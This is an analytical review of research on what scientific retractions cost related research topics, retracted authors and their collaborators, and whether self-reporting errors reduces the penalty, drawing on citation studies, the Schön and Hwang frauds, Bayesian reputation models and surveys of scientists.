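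Some of the study's other results point towards learning. Papers that had cited the retracted paper lost many citations, while those it had cited gained citations. If association alone tainted a paper, both groups should have lost citations. The version of the press release on the news site Phys.org gets this backwards, reporting that valid research loses credibility when a retracted study has cited it. The MIT News version is more accurate, referring to research "intellectually related" to the retracted study.

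Older papers escaped most of the damage. This also fits learning better than stigma, since a stigma attached to a topic should affect all of its papers.

The comparison between university scientists and companies is the best evidence for stigma, because both groups received the same news but only the university scientists turned away from related work. The comparison between fraud and error is weaker evidence, mainly because fraud cases involve more retractions. Together, the results suggest that scientists abandon work they have specific reasons to doubt, and that university scientists also abandon some sound work. It remains unknown how much of the 6% average loss is sound work.

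### Topics that were barren and topics that were not

Individual cases can show whether a topic turned out to be worth pursuing, which averages can't. Azoulay and colleagues use the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön as their example of learning. At Bell Labs in New Jersey, he reported spectacular results with transistors made from organic materials. These transistors are switches in which an electric field controls the current. According to the American Physical Society (APS), an investigating committee found in September 2002 that he had committed misconduct in at least 16 cases, and it cleared his co-authors.

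Other laboratories had already been trying to repeat his work. Physics Today (2002) explains that the superconductivity he had reported would require electric fields of up to about 80 million volts per centimetre. Researchers trying to reproduce it, such as Arthur Ramirez at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had reached about 15 million.

Schön had also claimed that he had made a transistor from a layer of organic material one molecule thick. Delta, Delft University of Technology's newspaper, describes how the postdoctoral researcher Jeong-O Lee and her colleagues there recreated that experiment. Semiconductor Digest's *Another nail in Schon's research coffin* (2003) reports that two independent attempts to make these transistors produced no working devices. Azoulay and colleagues write that later work suggests the effect is impossible with the materials Schön used.

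Physicists who gave up on these devices were therefore probably right. The failed experiments showed that the devices did not work, while the finding of fraud showed only that Schön had no good evidence that they worked. The failures concerned particular devices, so they would not have justified leaving organic electronics as a whole.

The researchers use Woo-Suk Hwang's stem cell fraud as their example of stigma, because some of the work that other scientists avoided later proved useful. The stem cells that Hwang claimed in 2004 to have obtained from a cloned embryo existed but had a different origin. Scientific American's *Korean Cloned Human Cells Were Product of "Virgin Birth"* reports that they probably came from parthenogenesis, in which an egg starts to develop into an embryo without fertilisation.

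Hwang's university had suspected parthenogenesis in January 2006, when its investigators found that 8 of 48 genetic markers in the cells did not match the supposed donor. In August 2007, Kim, Ng and colleagues presented much stronger evidence in *Recombination signatures distinguish embryonic stem cells derived by parthenogenesis*. They compared the chromosomes at about 500,000 points and found a pattern typical of parthenogenesis. Hwang's team had apparently failed to remove the DNA from one of 242 eggs and had not understood what it had made. Such cells could be valuable because they are a genetic match for the woman who provided the egg.

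The discovery was real, but there is less evidence that scientists neglected parthenogenesis because of the scandal. In 2006, Italian researchers said they had achieved it in humans, though they had not yet published their results. In June 2007, International Stem Cell Corporation in California reported several parthenogenetic cell lines, six of them from about 50 eggs. So at least two groups were working on the idea within about a year of the retraction. One was a company, which fits the pattern in the citation data, but one company is weak evidence.

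The fraud itself may also have caused some of the delay. Azoulay and colleagues quote the stem cell researcher Robert Lanza, who said in 2005 that the false paper had sent many scientists "on a wild goose chase". A quicker retraction would have reduced that harm.

The cloning method that Hwang claimed to have mastered also turned out to work. Scientific American's *Patient-Specific Human Embryonic Stem Cells Created by Cloning* reports that Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. Most other groups had given up long before, but they had reasons to leave besides the scandal. In 2006 researchers first reported a way to turn adult cells into stem cells without using eggs or embryos, and most of the field switched to it. US law also barred federal health funding for work that destroys embryos. Mitalipov, who had cloned monkey cells in 2007, said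 that most of the six years before the human result went into dealing with regulations.

### What happened to South Korean funding

The South Korean government's reaction was also more complicated than the five-year cut in investment that Azoulay and colleagues describe. The government blocked all stem cell research in 2006, according to AsiaNews' *Stem cell research resumes after cloning scandal* (2007). In February 2007 it restarted the programme with $33 million, 20% more than it had allocated the year before.

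Public investment nevertheless remained relatively low until 2011, according to Park's *South Korea Steps Up Stem-Cell Work*. That September, the president promised about $89 million for 2012 to restore the country's reputation, according to *S. Korea to revive stem cell research after scandal* (2011). These reports partly explain the disagreement with *Between fraud and hope*, which says that the government kept funding the field. The government stopped funding it for about a year and then spent modestly for several more.

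Restrictions on human eggs lasted longer. Dolgin reports in *S. Korea OKs stem cells again* that officials approved no research projects with human eggs for three years, until April 2009. A ban on using fresh eggs was still in force a decade after the scandal, according to Kim's *Stem cell research loses footing in Korea* (2016). Hwang had obtained eggs from female graduate students and on the black market, so the authorities had reasons for strict rules regardless of whether cloning was promising.

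Regulation is therefore a third reason a topic can shrink. A Korean scientist who stopped working with human eggs in 2006 may have trusted the research and had no fear for their reputation, but they no longer had permission to do the work. A count of papers or grants cannot distinguish regulation from stigma or from researchers learning that the topic is weak.

*Stepping Into and Out of the Void* (Weinryb and Bubela, 2015) gives more direct evidence about motives, from interviews with 11 representatives of seven South Korean funders. A company representative recalled, "We had to deal with our reputation", and an official at a public agency said that the public's doubts had spread to other basic research. But another official thought the scandal had helped increase the budget by making stem cells widely known. The scandal apparently damaged the field's reputation and also raised its profile,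 and funders responded to both.

### A question that survived a fraud

A scandal doesn't always drive researchers away. In 2014 the political scientists Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could lastingly increase support for same-sex marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, wanted to build on the study and found signs that the data were not real. They published their findings with Peter Aronow of Yale in May 2015. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, and the journal did so the same month.

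Broockman and Kalla then tested the idea themselves in a field experiment with about 500 voters in the Miami area, published in 2016. Conversations of around ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The effect did not depend on whether the canvasser was transgender, whereas the retracted paper had claimed that only gay canvassers had a lasting effect. A version of LaCour's main claim turned out to be right, even though his evidence was fraudulent.

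Broockman and Kalla may have been unusually free to continue. They had exposed the fraud, so people were unlikely to associate them with it, and they knew exactly which evidence was missing. Other scientists working on a tainted topic have neither advantage, especially when the retraction notice doesn't explain what went wrong.

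## How far does the penalty follow authors and their collaborators?

After a retraction, other scientists cite the authors' earlier papers about 10% less, even papers on other topics. The drop seems to be larger after misconduct than after an honest error, and within a team the less established authors usually lose the most citations. People who only worked with a scientist who committed misconduct on other projects may be cited 8% to 9% less, although the evidence for this is weaker. Some authors also stop publishing, which can't be seen in citations to their old papers.

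### Authors' work on other topics

An author's earlier papers could lose citations only because they share a topic with the retracted one. To separate the author's reputation from the topic's, *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) excludes all papers that PubMed's algorithm linked to the retracted paper, about 12% of these authors' earlier work. It also excludes papers published after the retraction, which might be worse because their authors had lost funding or colleagues.

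The researchers followed 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had at least one retraction, leaving out retractions that did not affect a paper's findings. They compared them with 759 authors whose articles appeared next to the retracted ones in the same journal issues. Citations to the faculty members' earlier work fell by 10.7% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% range of about 5% to 16%. Citations to papers on the retracted paper's topic by unconnected authors fell by about 6%.

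The two groups had followed the same trend before the retraction, and the gap between them was still growing ten years later. Authors with retractions in more than one year probably explain part of that growth. Without these 71 authors, the loss was 8.1% and changed little between the third and ninth years.

The researchers found clear public blame for only 24 of the 376 authors. The study covers only faculty, and the people blamed in notices and investigations are usually students, postdoctoral researchers or technicians. The 10% loss is therefore mostly a penalty for having supervised or co-written a bad paper.

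Authors can lose jobs and funding as well as citations. In 1987 the NIH censured Charles Glueck, a leading cholesterol researcher with 200 publications, for serious misconduct in one study. He had to resign from the University of Cincinnati and never received NIH funding again, but he found a job at a hospital and was still doing research in 2014.

The table shows how the loss varied with the cause of the retraction and the author's standing. The researchers counted an author as eminent if they were in the top quarter by citations or, in a separate analysis, by NIH funding. They counted cases with unclear intent as mistakes.

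| Authors | Loss after a mistake | Loss after misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.2% | 17.6% |
| Eminent by citations | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Less eminent by citations | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Eminent by funding | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Less eminent by funding | 12.6% | 14.1% |

The overall difference between the penalties for mistakes and misconduct is less certain than the reported 5% significance level suggests, because it reaches that level only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that misconduct cannot have the smaller penalty.

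They also conclude that misconduct hurts eminent authors more than it hurts less eminent ones. The evidence for this is thin, since the gap is 8 percentage points when they measure eminence by citations and 4 when they measure it by funding, both well within the margin of error. There is stronger evidence that eminent authors lose more after misconduct than after a mistake.

The subgroup estimates are rough. With eminence measured by citations, the loss for all misconduct cases is slightly larger than in either subgroup. This is possible only because the researchers re-estimated the effects of age and calendar year for each subgroup.

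### How much trust a retraction should cost

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger explain the pattern with a Bayesian model, which describes how people should revise their beliefs given new evidence. In the model, every author is either reliable or unreliable, and other scientists cannot observe which. An author's reputation, p, is the probability other scientists assign to the author being reliable. The strength of the signal, α, is the retraction rate of unreliable authors divided by that of reliable authors. If α is 1, a retraction carries no information about the author.

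A retraction lowers the author's reputation by

p(1 − p)(α − 1) / (p + (1 − p)α)

Suppose 100 authors each have a reputation of 0.8, so that 80 are reliable and 20 are not. If α is 6, then for every 80 retractions among the reliable authors there are 20 × 6 = 120 among the unreliable ones. Reliable authors then account for 80 of every 200 retractions, so a retraction lowers an author's reputation from 0.8 to 0.4. It would fall to 0.67 if α were 2, and to 0.14 if α were 25.

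The table gives the fall in reputation for three starting points.

| Reputation before | α = 2 | α = 6 | α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

A retraction that sends a weak signal does the most damage to authors whose reputations are uncertain, because people put a well-regarded author's retraction down to bad luck. A strong signal overrides a good reputation, so authors with more to lose are hurt more. If scientists treat a mistake as a weak signal and misconduct as a strong one, misconduct should hurt eminent authors most, as the estimates suggest. But an author whom everyone already trusts almost completely loses little in either case.

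These values of α are illustrations, not estimates. The researchers assume that citations depend exponentially on reputation, so a 0.66 fall in reputation would reduce an author's citations by 48%, far more than the drop they observed.

In the model, the penalty arises because readers treat a retraction as evidence about how careful or honest an author is, so it can be reasonable for them to doubt the author's unrelated papers. However, one of the model's predictions does not fit the data. If eminent authors are more reliable, and misconduct is a stronger sign of unreliability than other causes of retraction, misconduct should cause a smaller share of eminent authors' retractions than of other authors'. It caused 38% of eminent authors' retractions and 42% of other authors'.

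The researchers suggest that scientists may overestimate what misconduct reveals, or that more people hear about famous offenders. Scientists may also withhold citations to punish offenders and deter others. However, the sample includes only 110 eminent authors, so the true difference could be as large as 15 percentage points, or there may be no difference.

### How teams share the blame

Most retracted papers have several authors, and outsiders often can't tell who caused the problem. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of eminent scientists to receive most of the credit for joint work. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) compared coauthors on the same retracted paper to find out whether eminent scientists also receive most of the blame.

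The study covered 276 retractions from all sciences and 732 authors who each had only one retraction. It excluded self-reported retractions, which don't seem to lose authors any citations. It matched each author's earlier papers with control papers from the same field and year that had almost the same citation history up to the retraction.

On average, the authors' earlier papers lost 4.8% of their citations in the first two years and 13.0% from the fifth year on. Eminent authors lost little or nothing. One measure of eminence was the h-index, the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. An author with an average h-index lost 10.8%, and each standard deviation above the average reduced the loss by 2.9 percentage points.

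The penalty also depended on an author's co-authors. Ordinary authors' citations fell most when they had an eminent co-author, dropping about 15% further than those of eminent authors who also had an eminent co-author. Authors lost less when their team included newcomers, who had no earlier papers. An ordinary author whose co-authors were all newcomers avoided 88% of the loss suffered by an author with no newcomers on the team.

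Jin and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model for teams, in which a paper is false if any author's contribution is false. Suppose reliable authors make a fatal error in 1% of papers and unreliable authors in 10%. A student with a reputation of 0.5 writes a paper with a professor whose reputation is 0.99, and a journal retracts it. The student's reputation falls to 0.16 and the professor's to 0.98. If two students with reputations of 0.5 had written it together, each would have fallen only to 0.30. People who trust the professor blame the student, even though they don't know who did what.

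Eminent authors might instead escape blame because they design the research and leave the detailed work, where most errors occur, to others. Jin and colleagues found that adjusting for each author's position in the author list hardly changed their results. They also found that authors who had become eminent by the time of the retraction were protected on two of the three measures of standing, whereas eminence at publication gave no protection. This supports the explanation based on reputation, because an author's reputation can change after publication while their role in the work stays fixed.

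The pattern disappeared when the culprit was obvious. When a group of retracted papers had a single author in common, who was presumably at fault, that author lost many citations regardless of standing. The co-authors gained some, perhaps because of the publicity.

This study's finding and Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger's finding that eminent authors can lose the most can both be true. Azoulay and colleagues compared faculty members involved in different retractions, while Jin and colleagues compared members of the same team, including students. An eminent professor can lose less than their own student and still lose more than a lesser-known professor in a similar scandal.

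The studies also cover different kinds of retraction. Jin and colleagues excluded authors with several retractions from their main analysis, which removed many of the worst frauds. In the table above, an author with a reputation of 0.99 loses almost nothing when the signal is weak but 0.19 when it is strong. The studies' results for weaker signals are similar, since the best-funded authors in the other study lost only 2.7% after a mistake.

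Jin and colleagues also give a less convincing explanation. They write that the guilty person is usually obvious in the other study, and that that study found significant penalties only for misconduct. But few of the 376 faculty members had been blamed, and the 8.2% loss after mistakes was statistically significant.

Jin and colleagues also kept earlier papers on the retracted paper's topic in their sample, so their estimated losses probably include some of the damage to the topic itself. That damage would not easily explain why coauthors of the same paper fared so differently. The gap between eminent and ordinary authors remained when the researchers looked only at earlier papers that the retracted paper had cited.

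### Collaborators who took no part

The penalty may even reach people who had nothing to do with the bad paper. *Guilt by association* (Hussinger and Pellens) examined 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity found misconduct between 1993 and 2008. The office oversees investigations into research funded by the country's public health agencies. The study compared 856 scientists who had published with the guilty person in the previous five years, but had not worked on the affected papers, with 1,149 collaborators of scientists who had held similar grants.

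After the office published its finding, the collaborators' papers, excluding any written with the guilty scientist, received 8% to 9% fewer citations than the controls' papers. The loss was 34% for the quarter of collaborators with the fewest earlier citations and 20% for the next quarter. The top quarter had no clear loss, so a strong reputation seems to protect people here too.

Hussinger and Pellens interpret this as stigma by mere association. The term comes from research on Hollywood during the Red Scare, when actors were less likely to get film roles if they had worked with someone who was later blacklisted. Neither those actors nor the scientists in this study could have known how the association would harm them.

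The evidence about collaborators is weaker than the evidence about the authors themselves, because the researchers looked at different papers each year instead of following a fixed set of old ones. They counted the citations that each year's papers had received by late 2014. The figures after a finding of misconduct therefore cover new papers, which may have been worse or on less popular topics. The collaborators published as many papers as before, but that does not show that the papers were as good.

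The result also depends on how the researchers counted citations. When they counted yearly citations to recent papers, three of their four models showed almost no loss. The fourth, which adjusted for all fixed differences between individuals, showed a loss of about 9%.

The timing is also puzzling. Collaborators' papers from two and three years before the finding were cited as often as the controls' papers, but those from the year before received 14% fewer citations. Hussinger and Pellens suggest that rumours spread during the investigation, which takes the office about half a year on average. *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?*, a Retraction Watch interview with them, raises the objection that investigations are notoriously secret. They replied that hints of trouble might still leak out, and that journals and other scientists sometimes publicly raise doubts before a formal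 inquiry.

Their other explanation is how citations are counted. A paper published a year before the finding collects most of its citations after it, so it can lose citations even if nobody had heard a rumour. This must account for some of the early drop.

Neither explanation accounts for how sudden the drop was. Papers from two years before the finding also had many citations still to come, so they should have lost nearly as much, whether readers turned away because of rumours or because of the finding. The yearly estimates may be too imprecise to show a gradual decline. Or the collaborators' new work may have changed, for instance because the investigation disrupted their projects, in which case part of the loss would not be due to stigma.

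It is also unclear whether naming the culprit protects collaborators. The Office of Research Integrity names the guilty scientist and describes the offence, yet collaborators in these cases apparently lost citations. Hussinger and Pellens regard their estimate of this loss as an upper limit, because scientists with NIH grants are more prominent than most. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that innocent co-authors gained citations when one person was clearly responsible.

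### Who stops publishing

Old papers can keep being cited at the same rate even if their author has left science. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) followed 14,579 authors on 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015, and reports that 45.9% stopped publishing in the year of the retraction or the year before.

The 45.9% is a share of only those authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, so it doesn't mean that a retraction ends almost half of careers. Many people also publish once or twice as students and then leave research for ordinary reasons. If a journal retracts a student's only paper in the year it appears, the student counts as having left around the time of the retraction, regardless of their plans.

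To account for ordinary departures, Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 retracted authors with similar authors who had no retraction, and found that the retracted authors left earlier. But they compared career lengths only for retracted authors with a known year of departure, so the result is better evidence of when people left than of how many did.

They also modelled the yearly rate of leaving research among all the retracted authors. Adjusted for experience, field and gender, their estimate implies the rate was nearly six times as high after a retraction as before it. This is probably too high, because everyone in the sample had to stay in research long enough to publish the paper that was later retracted, so hardly anyone could have left before then.

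*Costly Collaborations* (Mongeon and Larivière, 2014) offers a simpler baseline by counting how many coauthors published nothing in the five years after a retraction. It covers biomedical papers retracted between 1996 and 2006 and excludes every author whom investigators or retraction notices had held responsible.

| Authors | All | First authors only |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent co-authors, retraction for fraud | 27.6% | 39.1% |
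| Co-authors, retraction for error | 20.3% | 22.2% |
| Control authors | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Compared with the controls, about 15 more in every 100 co-authors disappeared after a fraud, and 8 more after an error. These losses are serious, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 45.9%. The 12.1% baseline is somewhat uncertain, because the number of departed control authors printed next to it would give 19%. The 12.1% fits the paper's other data better, but if 19% were right, errors would have almost no effect on co-authors. The figure for first authors after fraud is also uncertain, because it is based on only 45 people.

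Mongeon and Larivière found that 45 of the 79 scientists officially responsible for a fraud published nothing in the next five years.

Publicity seems to make leaving more likely. Memon and colleagues measured how often news sites, blogs and social media mentioned each retraction, and found that authors left sooner when their retractions got more attention. One of their examples is the retracted study of canvassing and same-sex marriage, whose first author stopped publishing. However, serious fraud attracts more attention than a small mistake, so the offence may explain part of the difference. About three-quarters of the retracted papers received no mentions in the six months before and after the retraction.

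Authors who continued to publish after a retraction kept more of their old collaborators over the next five years, and gained more new ones, than similar authors without a retraction. The collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive than those the other authors kept, but their new ones were more highly cited. However, the comparison excludes authors who left research, and these may include the ones whose colleagues abandoned them.

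### A study that found no loss

*Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* (Maimone, Appel and colleagues, 2025) found no significant loss of citations among scholars accused of scientific misconduct. The study compared 30 accused scholars from 18 disciplines, half accused of scientific misconduct and half of sexual misconduct, with 142 matched controls. In the three years after an accusation of scientific misconduct, the scholars' papers lost an estimated 0.74 citations a year relative to the controls.

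This estimate is too imprecise to contradict the larger studies. Its 95% range runs from a loss of about 2.1 citations per paper a year to a gain of 0.6. If a typical paper received ten citations a year, the range would include a 20% loss. The study found no significant loss even for the accused scholars' retracted papers, although such papers lose most of their citations in larger samples.

| Study | People who might lose citations | Papers | Years afterwards | Loss |
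|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger | 376 authors of retracted papers | Earlier ones on other topics | Up to 10 | 10.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | 732 authors of retracted papers | Earlier ones | 5 or more | 4.8%, later 13.0% |
| Hussinger and Pellens | 856 uninvolved collaborators | New ones each year | 3 | 8–9% |
| Maimone and colleagues | 15 scholars accused of scientific misconduct | All | 3 | None detected |

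Three years may also be too short to detect a slow decline, which Maimone and colleagues acknowledge they could have missed. Jin and colleagues found that most of the loss appeared later.

Their best evidence against a penalty comes from papers with seven or fewer authors, where readers are more likely to notice the accused person's name. Citations to these papers rose by 0.46 a year relative to the controls, but this could easily be chance, because with only 15 scholars, a few unusual careers could produce it.

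The scholars accused of sexual misconduct did lose citations, about two per paper per year relative to their controls. Their alleged behaviour gave no reason to doubt their research, so the drop probably didn't happen because other scientists learned something about its quality. Scientists apparently sometimes avoid citing people they disapprove of or don't want to be associated with.

When Maimone and colleagues asked 240 academics whose article they would rather cite, 85% chose a scholar accused of sexual harassment over one accused of fabricating data. Citation records, if anything, show a larger penalty for harassment. Scientists may not know why they stopped citing someone, or may not admit it, so asking them is unlikely to settle how much of the penalty is stigma.

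## Are authors who report their own errors penalized less?

Authors who report their own errors appear to be penalized less. In the main study of this question, scientists' earlier papers lost about 7% of their yearly citations after a retraction that the scientists had not reported themselves. When they had reported the error, there was no measurable loss. It is unclear whether self-reporting caused the difference, because authors may mostly report innocent errors, or those who report them may already be more trusted. The study also covers only the authors' own papers, so it doesn't show that self-reporting protects anyone else.

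### Losses after self-reported and other retractions

Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, collected retraction notices from all disciplines in the Web of Science, a large citation database, focusing on the years since 2000. Of the 1,423 retractions, nearly half were in biology and medicine. In 312 of the 1,423 cases (21.9%), the authors had reported the error to the journal. The researchers call these retractions self-reported, though someone else may have found the error first.

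The main analysis excludes authors with several retractions. It covers 667 retracted papers and 1,737 authors, who had written 45,039 earlier papers, or about 26 each. None of the earlier papers was retracted. The researchers found these papers by following each author's self-citations back from the retracted paper, first to the papers it cited, then to the papers those cited, and so on.

Each earlier paper has two control papers with a similar citation history, one cited slightly more and one slightly less. The main analysis uses only the earlier papers whose citation history exactly matched the average of their two controls, which is about two-thirds of them.

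| Change in yearly citations | Not self-reported | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers, first two years | −4.7% | No significant change |
| Earlier papers, five or more years later | −12.5% | About zero |
| Earlier papers, average | −6.9% | No significant change |
| Retracted paper, five or more years later | −81.5% | −86.2% |

The retracted papers lost over 80% of their citations whether or not their authors had reported the errors. Other scientists had therefore heard about the self-reported retractions, so a lack of awareness alone doesn't explain why the authors' earlier work escaped a penalty.

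Each earlier paper loses 0.091 citations a year. Over 26 papers, that adds up to 2.4 a year, nearly as many as the 2.9 that the average retracted paper loses. After five years or more, the combined loss reaches 5.4 citations a year.

The losses also reached papers only distantly connected to the retracted one. Papers three or four steps away in the author's chain of self-citations lost 14.3%, and papers published six to ten years before the retracted one lost 7.2%. This suggests readers reacted to the author and did not just avoid work that relied on the bad result.

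The later study by Jin and colleagues found similar losses after retractions that were not self-reported, but it is not independent confirmation because the same four researchers used the same database.

### Does reporting an error make the difference?

People who fabricate data rarely turn themselves in, so comparing self-reported retractions with other retractions partly compares honest error with misconduct. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may be "more innocuous or explainable".

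Harmless errors are also the easiest to admit. In November 2026 the US National Academies postponed their own report on corrections and retractions by five days because some references got authors' first names wrong, according to their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026). Admitting this did them little harm, since the references still pointed to real and relevant publications.

The kind of error may not explain everything, though. In Azoulay and colleagues' study of US medical school faculty, authors' earlier work lost 8.2% of its citations even after retractions for mistakes. If self-reported errors were just ordinary mistakes, we would expect a similar loss, not zero. This is only weak evidence that reporting matters, because the 8.2% comes from a different group of scientists and includes cases where intent was unclear.

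The loss after self-reporting may also not be zero, since a real loss can fail to reach statistical significance, especially in a smaller group. The significance level that Lu and colleagues report for the 12.5% loss implies a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points. If self-reported cases made up a fifth of the main sample, as they did of all retractions, their standard error would be roughly twice as large, and the 95% range around zero could extend up to 12 points in either direction. This is a worst case, and the range may be much narrower, but a loss of several percent may well be compatible with the data.

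Authors who report their own errors may also differ from those who don't. Matching papers by citation history ensures that they had received equal attention, but not that people trusted their authors equally. A scientist with a reputation for care may be both more willing to report an error and more easily forgiven. Jin and colleagues found that eminent authors lost little even when the retraction was not self-reported. If self-reporters tend to be eminent, their earlier work could escape the penalty whether or not reporting helps.

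### What reporting may reveal about an author

Reporting an error could protect authors by changing what others infer about them. The Bayesian model that Azoulay and colleagues used for reputations can illustrate this with invented numbers.

In the earlier example, reliable authors accounted for 80 of every 200 retractions, and a retraction lowered an author's reputation from 0.80 to 0.40. Suppose reliable authors report 60% of their errors themselves, unreliable authors report 10%, and others eventually expose the rest.

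| Retractions | Reliable authors | Unreliable authors | Author's reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 48 | 12 | 0.80 |
| Exposed by others | 32 | 108 | 0.23 |
| All | 80 | 120 | 0.40 |

Authors who report their own errors keep their reputation of 0.80, because reporting an error raises their reputation as much as the error lowers it. If someone else exposes the error, the authors lose more than they would if nobody ever reported their own errors, because readers also hold their silence against them.

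In this example, reporting helps only because unreliable authors rarely do it. If a journal forced everyone to report their errors, readers would learn no more from a self-reported retraction than from any other, and each author's reputation would fall to 0.40. So even if reporting helped authors in the 2013 study, requiring it might not spare others the penalty.

### How to separate the report from the error

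A better test would compare errors of the same kind. For example, when a bug in widely used software affects many papers, some authors report it and others wait until someone complains. Comparing the two groups would remove most of the difference between honest error and misconduct. But authors would still choose whether to report, and the more trusted ones might again be more likely to do so.

An experiment could show whether authors are penalized less for reporting their own errors. Suppose a team of auditors finds serious errors in a few hundred papers. They privately warn half of the authors, picked at random, and give them a month to report the error. They send the other errors straight to the journals. Both groups would have similar errors and reputations, so if the warned authors later lost fewer citations, the opportunity to report must have helped them. Nobody seems to have run this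 experiment. It would need a large sample, since the expected difference is only several percent.

### Effects on other people's work

The 2013 study does not show that self-reporting protects a topic or anyone else who works on it. Lu and colleagues describe "chain reactions" that extend up to four degrees of separation from the retracted paper, but every paper in these chains is by an author of the retracted paper, so they don't show that the damage spreads from one scientist to the next.

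The closest evidence on how self-reporting affects other people's work is that related papers had no detectable loss of citations after retractions for honest error. That comparison groups retractions by reason, not by who reported the error, and someone other than the authors may have exposed many of the honest errors. An honest error may do equally little harm to a topic whoever reports it. A frank report from the authors might still help others working on the topic, because the authors know best what went wrong and which other results could share the fault. Citation studies have not tested this.

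### What people think of scientists who admit being wrong

Experiments with imaginary scientists can keep the error the same and change only the response. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that an independent laboratory had twice failed to repeat a finding and had publicised the failure. In one version, the original author conceded that the finding seemed wrong; in the other, the author doubted the replication and still believed in the effect.

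Participants rated the damage to the author's reputation from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most damage. Those who judged another scientist gave an average of 2.09 when the author conceded and 2.38 when the author did not. The difference is about half a standard deviation.

Conceding had the largest effect on how participants judged the original study, including whether they suspected questionable research practices. It had less effect on their suspicions about the author's other work, where the difference in scores (2.05 and 2.27) was not quite statistically significant. Those suspicions are the measure closest to what the citation study found, so the experiment supports that finding only weakly.

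Other participants imagined that the failed finding was their own. They expected more damage than those judging someone else did, 2.87 on average compared with 2.24, and Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication hurts them. However, the participants who imagined their own finding rated what "other scientists" would think, while those judging someone else rated what they themselves would think. The difference may simply reflect a belief that they are fairer than their colleagues. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites survey evidence that scientists' fears may be justified.

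Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 US adults about a researcher who had published an interesting result. Respondents rated the researcher's ability and ethics, then rated them again after later events. The table shows some of the changes, in standard deviations.

| Later event | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else repeats the result successfully | +0.27 | +0.28 |
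| The researcher fails to repeat it and publishes the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher fails to repeat it and dismisses the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher moves on without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing one's own failure raised a researcher's perceived ability as much as being proved right did, and raised their perceived ethics more. Smaller samples of 428 students and 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, although the psychology researchers were more forgiving of people who moved on without checking.

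These answers probably overstate the rewards for honesty. The same respondents judged all of the events, so they could easily see which behaviour they were supposed to approve of. The psychology researchers also thought that a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring but reliable results, even though more of them considered the second the better scientist. Being respected for honesty may therefore do little to help a scientist's career.

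### Rewarding honesty or punishing denial

Fetterman and Sassenberg had no neutral condition, so their results can't show whether conceding helps or refusing hurts. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested this by having members of the German-speaking public read invented interviews with a psychologist.

In their first experiment, with 337 people, the psychologist either doubted one of his earlier studies or insisted that it had no weaknesses. Readers found him more honest and well-meaning when he expressed doubt, but no more or less competent. The second experiment, with 365 people, added a version in which he said nothing either way. The table gives the average ratings, on a six-point scale, from the 288 people included in this part of the analysis.

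| Rating | Denied any doubt | Said nothing | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

The small differences between expressing doubt and saying nothing could be chance, but denying any doubt was clearly worse. The psychologist only called his findings preliminary, though, which is much easier than admitting that a paper is wrong. In an earlier experiment by Hendriks and colleagues, which Altenmüller and colleagues discuss, a science blogger who admitted an error seemed more honest but less expert.

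The citation losses may therefore partly reflect a penalty for denial, since retractions that are not self-reported probably include many in which the authors fought the accusation. If so, authors who promptly accept an error that someone else exposed may do as well as those who report their own. A citation study could test this by comparing authors who cooperated with authors who resisted, using only retractions that outsiders started.

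All of these experiments measure what people say about someone they have just read about. A scientist choosing references may not remember who reported an error years ago. Academics' stated preferences about whom to cite have also predicted actual citations poorly.

### Most known errors stay private

Authors who formally report an error are unusual. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 316 scientists, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. Those who had each described the case for which they felt most responsible, and only 17% of these cases were public. The scientists had mostly disclosed them in a later paper, a conference talk or on social media, where a reader of the original article might never see the admission.

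Among those who had kept quiet, 68% said they were not sure enough that the finding was wrong, and 46% thought disclosure was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention. A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. Only 24% worried about how others would see their loss of confidence, so removing the fear of stigma might persuade only a minority to speak up. But some may have understated this fear, since "I wasn't sure" is more comfortable to say. The participants came mainly from mailing lists and social media groups, many of them for psychologists, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

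A more recent survey by Bordignon, *On and off-the-record correction practices* (2025), is consistent with this. According to a summary quoted by Mind Matters, researchers prefer to deal with errors in private letters, conversations or teaching, though only 2% of those invited took part.

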